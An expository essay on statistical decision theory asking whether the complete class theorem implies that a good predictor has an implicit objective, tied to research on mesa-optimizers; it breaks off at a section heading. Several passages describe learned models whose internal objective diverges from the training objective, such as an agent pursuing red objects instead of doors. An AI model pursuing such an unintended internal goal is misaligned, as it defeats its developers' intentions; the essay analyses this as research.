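# Does good inference imply that a model has an implicit objective?

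## The question and the terms it needs

Statistical decision theory studies mathematically how to choose well when the best choice depends on facts that the data only partly reveal. Abraham Wald laid its foundations in the 1940s. One of its central results, the complete class theorem, starts from a fixed loss, which measures how bad each output is in each state of the world. A method of turning data into outputs is admissible if no other method has an average loss at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Under regularity conditions, every admissible method either has the lowest average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states or is a limit of methods that do.

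Separate research in AI safety examines what training produces inside a neural network. Training is an optimization process because it searches for network settings that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered the case in which the trained network runs its own optimization process, towards an objective that no programmer specified. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and warned that its objective might match the programmers' during training but differ from it later.

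The two subjects meet in an argument about predictors. A predictor is a system that maps observations to a forecast, either a probability or a single value; a language model that assigns probabilities to the next word is one. Some readers of the theorem reason that a predictor which infers well must be optimizing something, and that worries about learned optimizers therefore apply to it. Written out, the argument runs:

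1. The trained predictor infers well from its observations.
2. Good inference is admissible: no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some state.
3. Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior and loss: it has the lowest average loss when the prior supplies the weights.
4. So the predictor has an implicit objective, namely to minimize that loss.
5. So arguments about mesa-optimizers apply to the predictor.

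The conclusion would be strong because it would let us learn about the inside of a large network, which is hard to read, from forecasting performance that anyone can measure. The argument depends on several technical terms and on the ordinary word "objective", which has more than one meaning.

### A predictor for coin flips

A coin lands heads with some unknown probability. Ten flips give seven heads, and the task is to forecast the probability that the eleventh lands heads. The observed frequency is 0.7. After h heads in n flips, Laplace's rule gives (h+1)/(n+2), which here is 8/12, or about 0.667.

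These two answers fit the flips almost equally well. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the probability of k heads in n flips, when each flip lands heads with probability p, as C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) counts the possible orderings. This quantity is called the likelihood when it is treated as a function of p with the data held fixed. For seven heads in ten flips, the likelihood peaks at 0.267 when p = 0.7 and is still 0.260 when p = 8/12. Hanada stresses that many people find it natural to pick the peak, but no theorem requires it.

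A neural network can learn to make such forecasts without a programmer writing either formula into it. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and computes a training loss J that grows with the errors. It then shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers J, replacing w with w − ε ∂J/∂w, where ε is a small step size. Hanada compares this to letting a ball roll downhill in the dark in short stages, which finds a low point but perhaps not the lowest. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the examples, and separate test data show whether the network has learned a pattern or only memorized its training set.

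For the coin, a programmer could simulate many coins, drawing each one's probability of heads uniformly from between 0 and 1. The network receives ten flips of a coin and outputs a forecast a for the eleventh. The training loss for that coin is (y−a)², where y is 1 if the eleventh flip lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A forecast of 0.667 gives a loss of 0.111 for heads and 0.444 for tails. Among the simulated coins that showed seven heads in ten flips, about two thirds land heads on the next flip, so a forecast of 8/12 gives these coins the lowest average loss, and training pushes the network's output towards it.

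### The vocabulary of decision theory

The theorem applies to rules regardless of how they arose, so the description of the predictor should leave out its training. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, and *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) both give the standard description. *On Experiments* presents the decision problem as a game between nature and a decision maker.

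The **state** of the world, written θ, is whatever is unknown and matters for the outcome. For the coin, θ is the probability of heads. The **observation** x is the data the decision maker sees, here the record of ten flips, and the likelihood gives its probability for each θ. A **decision rule** δ maps each observation x to an output δ(x), though it may also randomize among outputs. Laplace's rule is δ(x) = (h+1)/(n+2), and a network that always outputs the same numbers as Laplace's rule is the same decision rule for the purposes of the theorem.

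The **loss** L(θ, a) measures how bad output a is when the state is θ. A common choice for the coin is squared error, (θ−a)². If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, a forecast of 0.667 has a loss of about 0.0044. Training used the eleventh flip, y, in place of θ, because the network never has access to θ. This doesn't change which forecasts score best on average, because (y−a)² averaged over the flip equals θ(1−θ) + (θ−a)², and the first term doesn't depend on the forecast. In abramdemski's account, the loss encodes preferences, with lower loss meaning a better result, and this is how talk of objectives enters the theorem.

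A rule can be lucky or unlucky in the data it meets. Its **risk** removes the luck by averaging the loss over all the observations that a fixed state could produce:

R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(x))], with x drawn according to θ.

For ten flips and squared error, Laplace's rule has risk (1 + 6θ(1−θ))/144, and the plain frequency h/10 has risk θ(1−θ)/10. A rule that ignores the last five flips and reports the frequency in the first five has risk θ(1−θ)/5.

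| Rule | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h+1)/12 | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0107 | 0.0069 |
| h/10 | 0.0250 | 0.0210 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| frequency in first five flips | 0.0500 | 0.0420 | 0.0180 | 0 |

Each rule thus has a profile of risks, one for every state, and two profiles can cross. Laplace's rule has a lower risk than the plain frequency when θ lies between about 0.14 and 0.86 and a higher risk outside that range, so neither is better in every state. By contrast, the ten-flip frequency has the same risk as the five-flip rule at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and a lower risk everywhere in between.

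The five-flip rule is not **admissible**. A rule δ is admissible when no other rule δ′ has R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) for every θ and R(θ, δ′) < R(θ, δ) for at least one. Because the risk R depends on the loss, a rule is admissible only with respect to a particular loss.

Choosing between rules whose risk profiles cross requires weighing the states against each other. A **prior** π is a probability distribution over states before any observation. The average of R(θ, δ) over states, weighted by π, is a single number called the Bayes risk, r(π, δ). Under a uniform prior, which weights all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally, the Bayes risk is 1/72 (about 0.0139) for Laplace's rule, 1/60 (0.0167) for the plain frequency and 1/30 (0.0333) for the five-flip rule. A rule is **Bayes-optimal** for π when no rule has a lower Bayes risk. Laplace's rule is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior, but the plain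 frequency would have a lower Bayes risk than Laplace's rule under a prior with nearly all its weight close to θ = 1.

The prior in these definitions is a set of weights for taking an average, and nobody has to believe it. The same weights can describe a statistician's opinion or the mix of coins in a simulation.

### Three things called "objective"

With the vocabulary in place, "the predictor has an implicit objective" can mean at least three things.

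The **training loss** is the loss that the training process lowers by adjusting the weights, (y−a)² in the coin simulation. The programmers choose it, and it belongs to the training process. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base objective and point out that the network's output no longer depends on it directly after training ends. The weights are then fixed, so deleting the program that computed the loss would not change any forecast.

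An **as-if objective** is a loss that the model's behaviour would minimize, whether or not anything in the model represents it. Hubinger and colleagues define a similar concept, the behavioral objective, as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues concede that, by this definition, practically everything has an objective. Any system, even a brick, perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

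In a comment on abramdemski's post, the user jessicata drew the same distinction using Nash bargaining, a procedure for dividing gains between parties. Its result maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, so an observer can find suitable weights afterwards, even though the procedure never used them. jessicata added that the point also works as a criticism of Bayesianism, and abramdemski basically agreed.

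A **represented objective** is encoded inside the model and used there to choose among candidate outputs. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this description, and its mesa-objective is the objective it searches with. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching through possible designs.

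An objective counts as represented because of its role in the computation, whatever its label. Daniel Filan, interviewing Hubinger on the podcast AXRP (2021), described a badly written maze program that finds the shortest path: a variable called "my_utility" holds the path's length, and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the one the variable names suggest, and that anyone who could read the names but not the implementation would get it backwards.

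The coin example shows the difference between as-if and represented objectives. Suppose three networks give the same forecast for every record of ten flips, such as 8/12 after seven heads. The first stores a table of eleven forecasts, one for each possible number of heads. The second adds one to the number of heads and divides by twelve. The third stores thirteen candidate forecasts, from 0/12 to 12/12, and a formula for expected squared error under a uniform prior. It scores each candidate with the formula and outputs the one with the lowest expected error. The same training run could have produced any of the three, with the same training loss. Any as-if objective that fits one network on these records also fits the other two, but only the third, which scores candidates, is an optimizer by the 2019 definition.

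Real systems are harder to classify. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. Their play looks like a coherent attempt to win. Hubinger guessed that inside they were mostly a collection of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective, but nobody had the tools to check.

Researchers have since tried to study behaviour and internal representations together. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes towards a goal square. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to look for information about the maze. In mazes where a key opened nothing, the agent still picked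 it up in 17% of runs. An as-if objective fitted to those runs would have to either give the key some value or treat the detours as mistakes, and the moves alone are not enough to decide between the two. The probes recovered a coarse map with the rough positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. This is evidence that the model represents the goal's location, but more evidence would be needed to establish that it searches over candidates.

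Researchers disagree about whether a network contains goals that can be found this way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate classifier, given only the raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, because very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment was narrow, since it examined only the weights of tiny classifiers, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined the activity of a large model while it worked on a task.

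Which of the three the argument establishes matters most when the predictor meets something new. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there. In a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, an agent that searches with "reach something red" will competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. The coin networks would also behave differently from one another if the record grew to twenty flips. Given fifteen heads, the table has no entry, and the network that divides by twelve would forecast 16/12, which is not a probability. The searching network would still choose whichever candidate its stored formula scored best, even if that formula matched the training loss only for ten-flip records.

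Worries about mesa-optimizers require a represented objective, because they concern an objective inside the model that steers its outputs in situations that training did not cover. If the step from Bayes-optimality to an implicit objective establishes a represented one, the argument reaches its conclusion about mesa-optimizers as written. If it establishes only an as-if objective, the argument needs a further premise, that a predictor which behaves as though it were minimizing a loss does so by running an internal search that uses that loss. If "implicit objective" only means the training loss, the argument identifies an objective that the programmers already knew before training.

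## Writing a predictor as a decision rule and finding its prior

To apply the complete class theorem to a trained network, we treat the network as a decision rule δ. If the network forecasts from the number of heads h in ten flips, δ is a list of eleven forecasts, one for each h from 0 to 10. We then choose a set of states and a loss, and compute the risk R(θ, δ) in each state θ. A rule δ′ dominates δ, making δ inadmissible, if the risk of δ′ is no higher than that of δ in every state and lower in at least one.

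### The theorem for finitely many states

Suppose that there are k states, θ₁ to θₖ, and that decision rules may randomize. Fix a loss L under which every rule has finite risk in every state. The finite complete class theorem is then:

> If δ* is admissible under L, there are nonnegative weights π₁, …, πₖ that sum to 1 such that, for every decision rule δ,
> π₁R(θ₁, δ*) + … + πₖR(θₖ, δ*) ≤ π₁R(θ₁, δ) + … + πₖR(θₖ, δ).

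The weights are a prior, and the inequality means that δ* is Bayes-optimal for it.

Polson and Zantedeschi (*Bayes with No Shame*, 2026) and abramdemski give similar geometric proofs. Both represent each rule δ as a point, its risk vector r(δ) = (R(θ₁, δ), …, R(θₖ, δ)), which lists the rule's risk in each state. The risk set S contains the risk vectors of all rules. With two states, S is a region of the plane, and better rules lie further down and to the left.

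The risk set is convex, which means it contains the line segment between any two of its points. To reach a point between r(δ₁) and r(δ₂), a decision maker can pick δ₁ with probability λ and δ₂ with probability 1 − λ before looking at the data. The risk in each state is then λR(θ, δ₁) + (1 − λ)R(θ, δ₂), and varying λ from 0 to 1 traces out the segment.

Take an admissible rule δ* with risk vector r*. Let Q be the set of points that improve on r*, meaning that no coordinate is larger than in r* and at least one is smaller. Q is convex too. Because δ* is admissible, no rule has a risk vector in Q, so Q and S do not overlap.

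A hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate any two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are a nonzero vector π and a number c such that π·s ≥ c for every s in S and π·q ≤ c for every q in Q, where π·s stands for π₁s₁ + … + πₖsₖ. The vector π is the hyperplane's normal vector, meaning that it is perpendicular to the hyperplane. Since r* belongs to S, π·r* ≥ c. Since Q contains points as close to r* as we like, π·r* ≤ c. Therefore c equals π·r*, and every achievable risk vector s satisfies π·s ≥ π·r*.

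This is the inequality in the theorem, but we still have to show that π can serve as a prior. Lowering the jth coordinate of r* by any amount t > 0 gives a point in Q, so π·r* − tπⱼ ≤ π·r*, which means πⱼ is not negative. Dividing the normal vector π by the sum of its coordinates makes them add up to 1, which gives the prior.

The proof needs randomized rules, although most predictors do not randomize. This makes little difference for squared error, because squared error is convex. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) includes a proof that, under a convex loss, replacing a random output with its average never raises the risk. For example, a forecaster that tosses a coin to choose between 0.6 and 0.8 does no better than one that always answers 0.7. Randomized rules still matter in problems with a few separate actions, where a random choice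 between two actions cannot be replaced with their average.

### Three actions in two worlds

An example from abramdemski shows what randomization adds. There are two possible worlds and no observations, so a rule is only a choice of action. Each outcome has a value, and the loss is the negative of that value. One action is worth 2 in both worlds, written (2,2). The other two are worth (1,10) and (10,1). The last three columns of the table give the average value under three priors, where π₁ is the weight of world one.

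| Choice | World one | World two | π₁ = 0.1 | π₁ = 0.4 | π₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,10) | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| (10,1) | 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| even mix of (1,10) and (10,1) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

No prior makes (2,2) optimal. The average values of (1,10) and (10,1) are 10 − 9π₁ and 1 + 9π₁. These add up to 11 for every prior, so at least one of the two actions is worth 5.5 or more, while (2,2) is always worth 2. But if we compare only single actions, (2,2) seems admissible, because each of the others is worse than it in one world, so the theorem would be false here without randomization.

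Choosing between (1,10) and (10,1) with a fair coin gives an expected value of 5.5 in each world, which dominates (2,2). Every mix that picks (10,1) with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 also dominates (2,2). The admissible choices are (1,10), (10,1) and all mixes of the two, which together form a straight line between them.

Many priors can make the same action optimal. The action (1,10) is optimal whenever 10 − 9π₁ ≥ 1 + 9π₁, which holds for every prior that gives world one a weight of at most 1/2. An observer who sees an agent choose (1,10) can infer only that limit on the prior. One prior can also fit many rules, since at π₁ = 1/2 both actions and all their mixes tie. Rules and priors therefore do not correspond one to one in this example, although Van Rooyen describes picking an admissible algorithm as equivalent to picking a prior.

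Two priors can give the same best choice but rank the other options differently. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, interpret a prior as a ranking of all decision rules by their average risk. The action (1,10) ranks first whether π₁ is 0.1 or 0.4, but (2,2) ranks above (10,1) at 0.1 and below it at 0.4. An observer who sees the agent choose (1,10) therefore learns which action ranks first, but not what the agent would choose if (1,10) were unavailable.

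### Reading a prior off a list of forecasts

Observations often narrow the choice of priors. Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss is squared error. The Bayes-optimal forecast is then the average of 0.3 and 0.7, weighted by the probability of each kind given the flips. Seven heads in ten flips multiply the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. With an even prior, the 0.7 coin then has a probability of 0.967, and the forecast is 0.687.

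We can also run this calculation backwards, from a forecast to the prior it requires. Laplace's rule, (h+1)/12, forecasts 0.667 after seven heads. A mixture of the 0.3 and 0.7 coins gives this forecast only if the 0.7 coin has a probability of 11/12 after the flips, which requires a prior weight of about 27%. But after five heads the rule forecasts 0.5, which requires one of 50%. After nine heads it forecasts 0.833, which is higher than any mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 can give.

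No single prior fits the whole list, so by the theorem Laplace's rule is inadmissible in the two-coin problem. A direct calculation confirms this. For either kind of coin, Laplace's rule has a risk of 0.0157, while the Bayes rule for the even prior has a risk of 0.0107. Yet when the coin's probability of heads can be any number from 0 to 1, Laplace's rule is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior. Whether a predictor has a prior therefore depends on both the predictor and the states the analyst allows.

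Even with all those states allowed, the uniform prior is not the only one that fits. The forecasts for ten flips depend on the prior only through its first eleven moments, the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ¹¹. Consider a bag with just six kinds of coin:

| Probability of heads | 0.034 | 0.169 | 0.381 | 0.619 | 0.831 | 0.966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.086 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.180 | 0.086 |

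The unrounded numbers for this prior come from a standard method of numerical integration. With them, the prior has the same first eleven moments as the uniform prior, so it gives (h+1)/12 for every record of ten flips. The two priors give different forecasts on longer records. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the uniform prior gives 0.696 and the six-coin prior gives 0.623, because most of the weight has moved to the 0.619 coin. We therefore can't determine from the ten-flip forecasts which prior to use for the longer record.

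The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the same prior will work for records of different lengths. As Polson and Zantedeschi point out, a forecaster can be admissible at every length and still need a different prior for each. For example, after h heads in n flips, a predictor could use (h+1)/(n+2) for up to ten flips and (h+2)/(n+4) for longer records. At each length its rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives weight to every possible coin bias, but no single prior, updated after each flip, would produce all of its predictions.

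### The converse and the problem of zeros

By the theorem, an admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The converse needs a stronger condition. If δ is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive weight, and its Bayes risk is finite, then δ is admissible. Suppose some rule δ′ dominated δ. Then πⱼR(θⱼ, δ′) ≤ πⱼR(θⱼ, δ) for every state, and the inequality would be strict for at least one state because every πⱼ is positive. Summing over the states, δ′ would have a lower Bayes risk than δ, which contradicts the assumption that δ is Bayes-optimal.

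This argument fails if the prior gives some state zero weight, since an improvement in that state doesn't change the average. Suppose we add an action worth (0,10) to the earlier example. Under a prior with all its weight on world two, (0,10) ties with (1,10) at 10, so both are Bayes-optimal even though (1,10) dominates (0,10).

abramdemski calls a prior without zeros "non-dogmatic" and proves the converse for such priors separately. The post then gives the main theorem as an equivalence, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and van Rooyen does the same. The action (0,10) is a counterexample to the "if" half of that version.

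Requiring a prior without zeros in both directions would exclude some rules that no other rule dominates. In the two-coin problem, consider the rule that always forecasts 0.3. It has zero risk for the 0.3 coin. Any other rule sometimes gives a different forecast and so has positive risk for that coin, so no other rule dominates this one. But it is Bayes-optimal only for the prior that gives the 0.7 coin zero weight, because any positive weight on that coin would raise the best forecast above 0.3.

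Economists face the same difficulty with people in place of states. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that an outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when it survives some sequence of maximizations. The first round maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, in which some weights may be zero, and each later round breaks the remaining ties with new weights. There are at most as many rounds as people, and all weights are positive in the last round. For a decision rule, this amounts to a prior with backup priors that break ties.

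A single round is enough if the set of achievable outcomes (the risk set) has flat faces and finitely many corners, as it does when there are finitely many states, observations and actions. A rule is then admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior without zeros. The rule that always forecasts 0.3 is an exception because forecasts vary continuously between 0 and 1, which gives the risk set a curved edge.

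### The observed frequency

The rule h/10, which forecasts 0.7 after seven heads, shows how uninformative a recovered prior can be. Here θ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the loss is still squared error. There are now infinitely many states, but a version of the theorem still applies. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove it for a compact set of states (for numbers, closed and bounded), provided that each rule's risk varies continuously with the state and that the risk set contains its lower boundary. The coin problem meets these conditions. In their proof, the separating hyperplane becomes a linear function of whole risk profiles, and a representation theorem turns this function into an average over states, weighted by the prior.

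We can show that h/10 is admissible by giving each state θ the weight 1/(θ(1−θ)). These weights have an infinite total, so they are not a prior, but we can still use them to add up risks. Since h/10 has risk θ(1−θ)/10, its weighted total is 1/10. A rule that doesn't forecast 0 after zero heads has an infinite total, because the weights grow so fast near θ = 0, and so does a rule that doesn't forecast 1 after ten heads. For every other record, h/10 is the forecast that minimizes the weighted total. A rule that dominated h/10 would have a lower risk over a whole interval of states, since risks vary continuously, so its total would be below 1/10, which is impossible because 1/10 is the minimum.

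By the compact version of the theorem, h/10 must be Bayes-optimal for some prior. Let T = h/10, and let E denote the average over coins drawn from that prior and over their flips. Under squared error, the Bayes-optimal forecast is the average of θ given the record, so T equals that average and E[Tθ] = E[T²]. The frequency is also unbiased, which means that for each fixed θ the average of T is θ, so E[Tθ] = E[θ²]. Therefore

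E[(T−θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[Tθ] + E[θ²] = 0.

The left side is the Bayes risk of h/10, which equals the average of θ(1−θ)/10 over the prior. It is zero only if the prior puts all its weight on θ = 0 and θ = 1, that is, on coins that never or always land heads.

Under such a prior, records that mix heads and tails have probability zero and don't contribute to the average risk, so the prior gives no reason to forecast 0.7 rather than 0.2 after seven heads in ten flips. The rule that uses only the first five flips is also Bayes-optimal for this prior, even though h/10 dominates it, because it too forecasts 0 after ten tails and 1 after ten heads. The theorem therefore supplies a prior for h/10, but that prior cannot explain the forecast in our running example.

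Nearby priors explain the rule h/10 better. For a small positive number ε, the prior with density proportional to θ^(ε−1)(1−θ)^(ε−1) is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 and yields the forecast (h+ε)/(10+2ε). With ε = 0.01, the forecast after seven heads is 0.6996, even though the prior places more than 95% of its weight within 0.01 of 0 or 1. As ε approaches 0, the forecast approaches h/10.

### Infinitely many states

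If we exclude θ = 0 and θ = 1 from the possible states, h/10 remains admissible, but no prior makes it Bayes-optimal, because the only priors that did so put all their probability on those two values. The set of states is no longer compact, so the simple form of the theorem fails.

A standard example is estimating an unknown real number θ from a single measurement x with normally distributed error of variance 1. The obvious estimate is x, which is admissible under squared error and has a risk of 1 for every θ. An unbiased estimate like x can be Bayes-optimal only if its Bayes risk is 0, but the Bayes risk of x is always 1, so x is not Bayes-optimal for any prior probability distribution. For a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is xK/(K+1), with a Bayes risk of K/(K+1). When K is 100, the estimate is 0.990x and its Bayes risk is 0.990. As K grows, the Bayes estimate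 approaches x, and the difference between their Bayes risks shrinks towards 0.

Wald dealt with such cases by widening the class of Bayes rules. Duanmu and Roy trace how he and later statisticians showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. One modern version requires that every observation be possible in every state. It covers losses, such as squared error, that are strictly convex and grow without bound as the estimate moves away from the true value. Charles Stein found limits of Bayes rules that are inadmissible, so the converse fails again. Another approach allows "improper" priors, whose total weight is infinite. Equal weight on every real number gives the estimate x, just as the weights 1/(θ(1−θ)) gave h/10.

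Duanmu and Roy instead keep the prior's total probability at 1 and enlarge the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number). A normal prior can then have an infinitely large variance K. Under that prior, the estimate x has a Bayes risk of 1 and the lowest possible Bayes risk is K/(K+1), so the difference, 1/(K+1), is infinitesimal.

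Duanmu and Roy's main theorem is about extended admissibility, a weaker condition than admissibility. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule lowers the risk by at least some fixed ε > 0 in every state. They proved that a rule with finite risk is extended admissible if and only if, for some nonstandard prior, its Bayes risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. The theorem holds for any loss and any set of states. The proof again uses a separating hyperplane, applied to a set that contains all the ordinary states but can be treated as finite. To prove full admissibility, they require continuous risks and a prior that puts enough weight near every ordinary state. The weight requirement replaces the condition that the prior give every state positive probability.

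How much the infinite cases matter for a trained network depends on how the analyst models the world. Van Rooyen uses finite sets, arguing that a digital computer only manipulates finitely many states. The simple theorem applies to finite models, and an analyst who prefers a continuous model can use limits or nonstandard priors.

### The loss is an input

Every version of the theorem gives a prior for a loss chosen in advance, because the loss is used in the proof to compute the risk vectors. A common paraphrase, that every admissible rule is Bayesian for some utility function and some prior, makes it sound as though the theorem gives both.

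Whether a rule is admissible can depend on the loss. Polson and Zantedeschi consider h/n under log loss, where a forecast p has loss −log p if the flip lands heads and −log(1−p) if it lands tails. After ten tails, h/10 gives heads a probability of 0, so the loss is infinite if the next flip is heads. This happens with positive probability for every coin with θ strictly between 0 and 1, so h/10 has infinite risk for all these coins. The rule (h+½)/11, which forecasts 0.682 after seven heads, has finite risk for them and therefore dominates h/10 over this range. This makes h/10 inadmissible under log loss, although it is admissible under squared error.

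In other cases, changing the loss has no effect. Laplace's rule is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior under both squared error and log loss, because the best forecast under both is the average of θ given the record. Finding a suitable prior for Laplace's rule under either loss therefore doesn't show which loss, if any, the predictor uses. The prior can also depend on the loss. Under squared error, h/10 is Bayes-optimal for a prior confined to coins that never or always land heads. Dividing squared error by θ(1−θ) would make it Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior instead.

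abramdemski wanted to justify Bayesian decision-making by its consequences and tried to remove as many assumptions from the theorem as possible. The likelihoods can go if measurement errors count as part of the state, so that a world with a faulty thermometer reading is a different world from one with a correct reading. Coin tosses inside the world can take the place of probabilities for randomized rules. Even the numerical losses can come from something weaker, a ranking of gambles within each world, by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that turns consistent rankings into numerical utilities. But the rankings themselves remain an assumption. abramdemski describes the theorem as really being about compromise between different preference relations, one for each world, and notes that the worlds could just as well be people, with the prior giving each person's weight in a collective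 decision. The preferences are the starting point in both interpretations, and the theorem supplies the weights.

The third step of the argument about implicit objectives used the paraphrase that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior and loss. The correct version is that a rule admissible under a loss L chosen in advance is Bayes-optimal under L for some prior, or is a limit of rules that are. The next step gives the predictor the objective of minimizing "that loss", which is the loss L that the person applying the theorem chose.

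## Checking whether good inference is admissible

Simple counterexamples show that good inference is not always admissible and that admissibility does not guarantee good inference. The second step of the argument about implicit objectives treats good inference as admissible, because the complete class theorem would then apply to every predictor that infers well.

### Admissible rules that ignore the data

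A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 for the eleventh flip, even after ten heads in a row, has risk (θ−0.5)² under squared error. This risk is zero for a fair coin. Any other rule has a positive risk for that coin, so the constant forecast is admissible, as always forecasting 0.3 was in the two-coin problem.

The constant forecast does badly for most coins. Its risk at θ = 0.9 is 0.16, about 15 times that of Laplace's rule, and its Bayes risk under a uniform prior is 1/12, six times Laplace's. But a dominating rule must do at least as well in every state, so perfect performance in one state is enough to make a rule admissible.

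Requiring a prior without zeros excludes the constant forecast, which is Bayes-optimal only for the prior that puts all its weight on θ = 0.5, but still allows forecasts that barely respond to the data. For example, a prior with density proportional to θ⁹⁹⁹(1−θ)⁹⁹⁹ is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 and gives the forecast (h+1000)/2010, which is 0.501 after seven heads and 0.502 after ten. This rule is also admissible. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives weight to every region of a compact set of states and all risks vary continuously.

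TU Berlin's *James–Stein Estimation* calls admissibility "a weak notion" that does not single out one estimator. Admissibility rules out errors that a predictor could avoid without doing worse in any state, but it doesn't require the predictor to learn from its observations.

### Good rules that other rules dominate

Small imperfections can make a good predictor inadmissible. Suppose a network reads the ten flips one at a time, and its forecast depends slightly on their order. Seven heads and three tails can occur in 120 orders. The network forecasts 0.66 after half of these orders and 0.67 after the other half.

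Given seven heads, all 120 orders are equally likely whatever the coin's bias. The order therefore carries no information about θ and only adds noise to the forecast. Replacing both forecasts with 0.665 lowers the expected squared error after seven heads by 0.000025 for every coin that can land either way. The network is therefore inadmissible, although its forecasts are nearly perfect. Training rarely removes all dependence on such irrelevant details, so strictly requiring admissibility would exclude many networks that infer well.

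A standard statistical method can also be inadmissible by a wide margin. Suppose ten unrelated quantities have unknown means, and we measure each once, with normally distributed error of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. The usual method estimates each mean by its measurement, which gives a risk of 10 whatever the means are.

Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* that this method is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more. He thanked two colleagues who had "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

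The reason is that measurement error tends to push the list of measurements away from zero. If S is the sum of the squared measurements, its average is the sum of the squared true means plus 10. Moving the estimates back towards zero can correct for this. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gives an explicit rule, which for ten means multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/S. If S is 20, each estimate is 0.6 times its measurement.

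The risk of this rule is 10 − 64·E[1/(8+2K)], where K has a Poisson distribution whose mean is half the sum of the squared true means. When all the true means are zero, K is always 0 and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. The table shows how the risk changes with the true means when all ten are equal.

| Value of each of the ten means | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the usual estimate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
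| Risk of the James–Stein estimate | 2 | 6.21 | 8.62 | 9.33 |

The James–Stein risk approaches 10 as the means move away from zero but never reaches it. James and Stein showed that a similar rule also beats the usual estimate under losses that level off for large errors, which answered some statisticians' fear that the result depended on a loss that grows without limit.

The James–Stein rule is itself inadmissible. Maruyama and Strawderman point out that it shrinks too far when the measurements are close to zero. If S is 4, the factor 1 − 8/S is −1, so every estimate has the opposite sign to its measurement. When all ten true means are zero, the factor is negative for about 37% of data sets. The positive-part rule replaces a negative factor with 0, which lowers the risk at zero from 2 to about 1.26. In *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, Maruyama and Takemura (2025)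 credit Baranchik with proving in 1964 that this change improves on the original rule. Lawrence Brown's 1971 work implies that the positive-part rule is also inadmissible.

An inadmissible rule may be much worse than another rule or only slightly worse. The usual estimate of ten means can have five times the risk of a competing estimate, while the order-sensitive network loses almost nothing by being inadmissible. Stein thought that a method of shrinking separate groups of means was probably inadmissible, but that this was unlikely to matter in practice.

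Inadmissibility also does not show that each individual estimate is poor. Stein considered how shrinkage affects one large mean among many small ones. With 100 means, of which one is 10 and the rest are 0, the best shrinkage factor is about a half. The estimate of the large mean is then near 5, with a squared error of about 25, while the usual estimate's squared error averages 1. Shrinkage still reduces the total squared error from 100 to about 50. Someone who needs only the large mean would do better to use its own measurement, which is admissible when the loss counts only that mean's squared error.

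### Admissibility under other criteria

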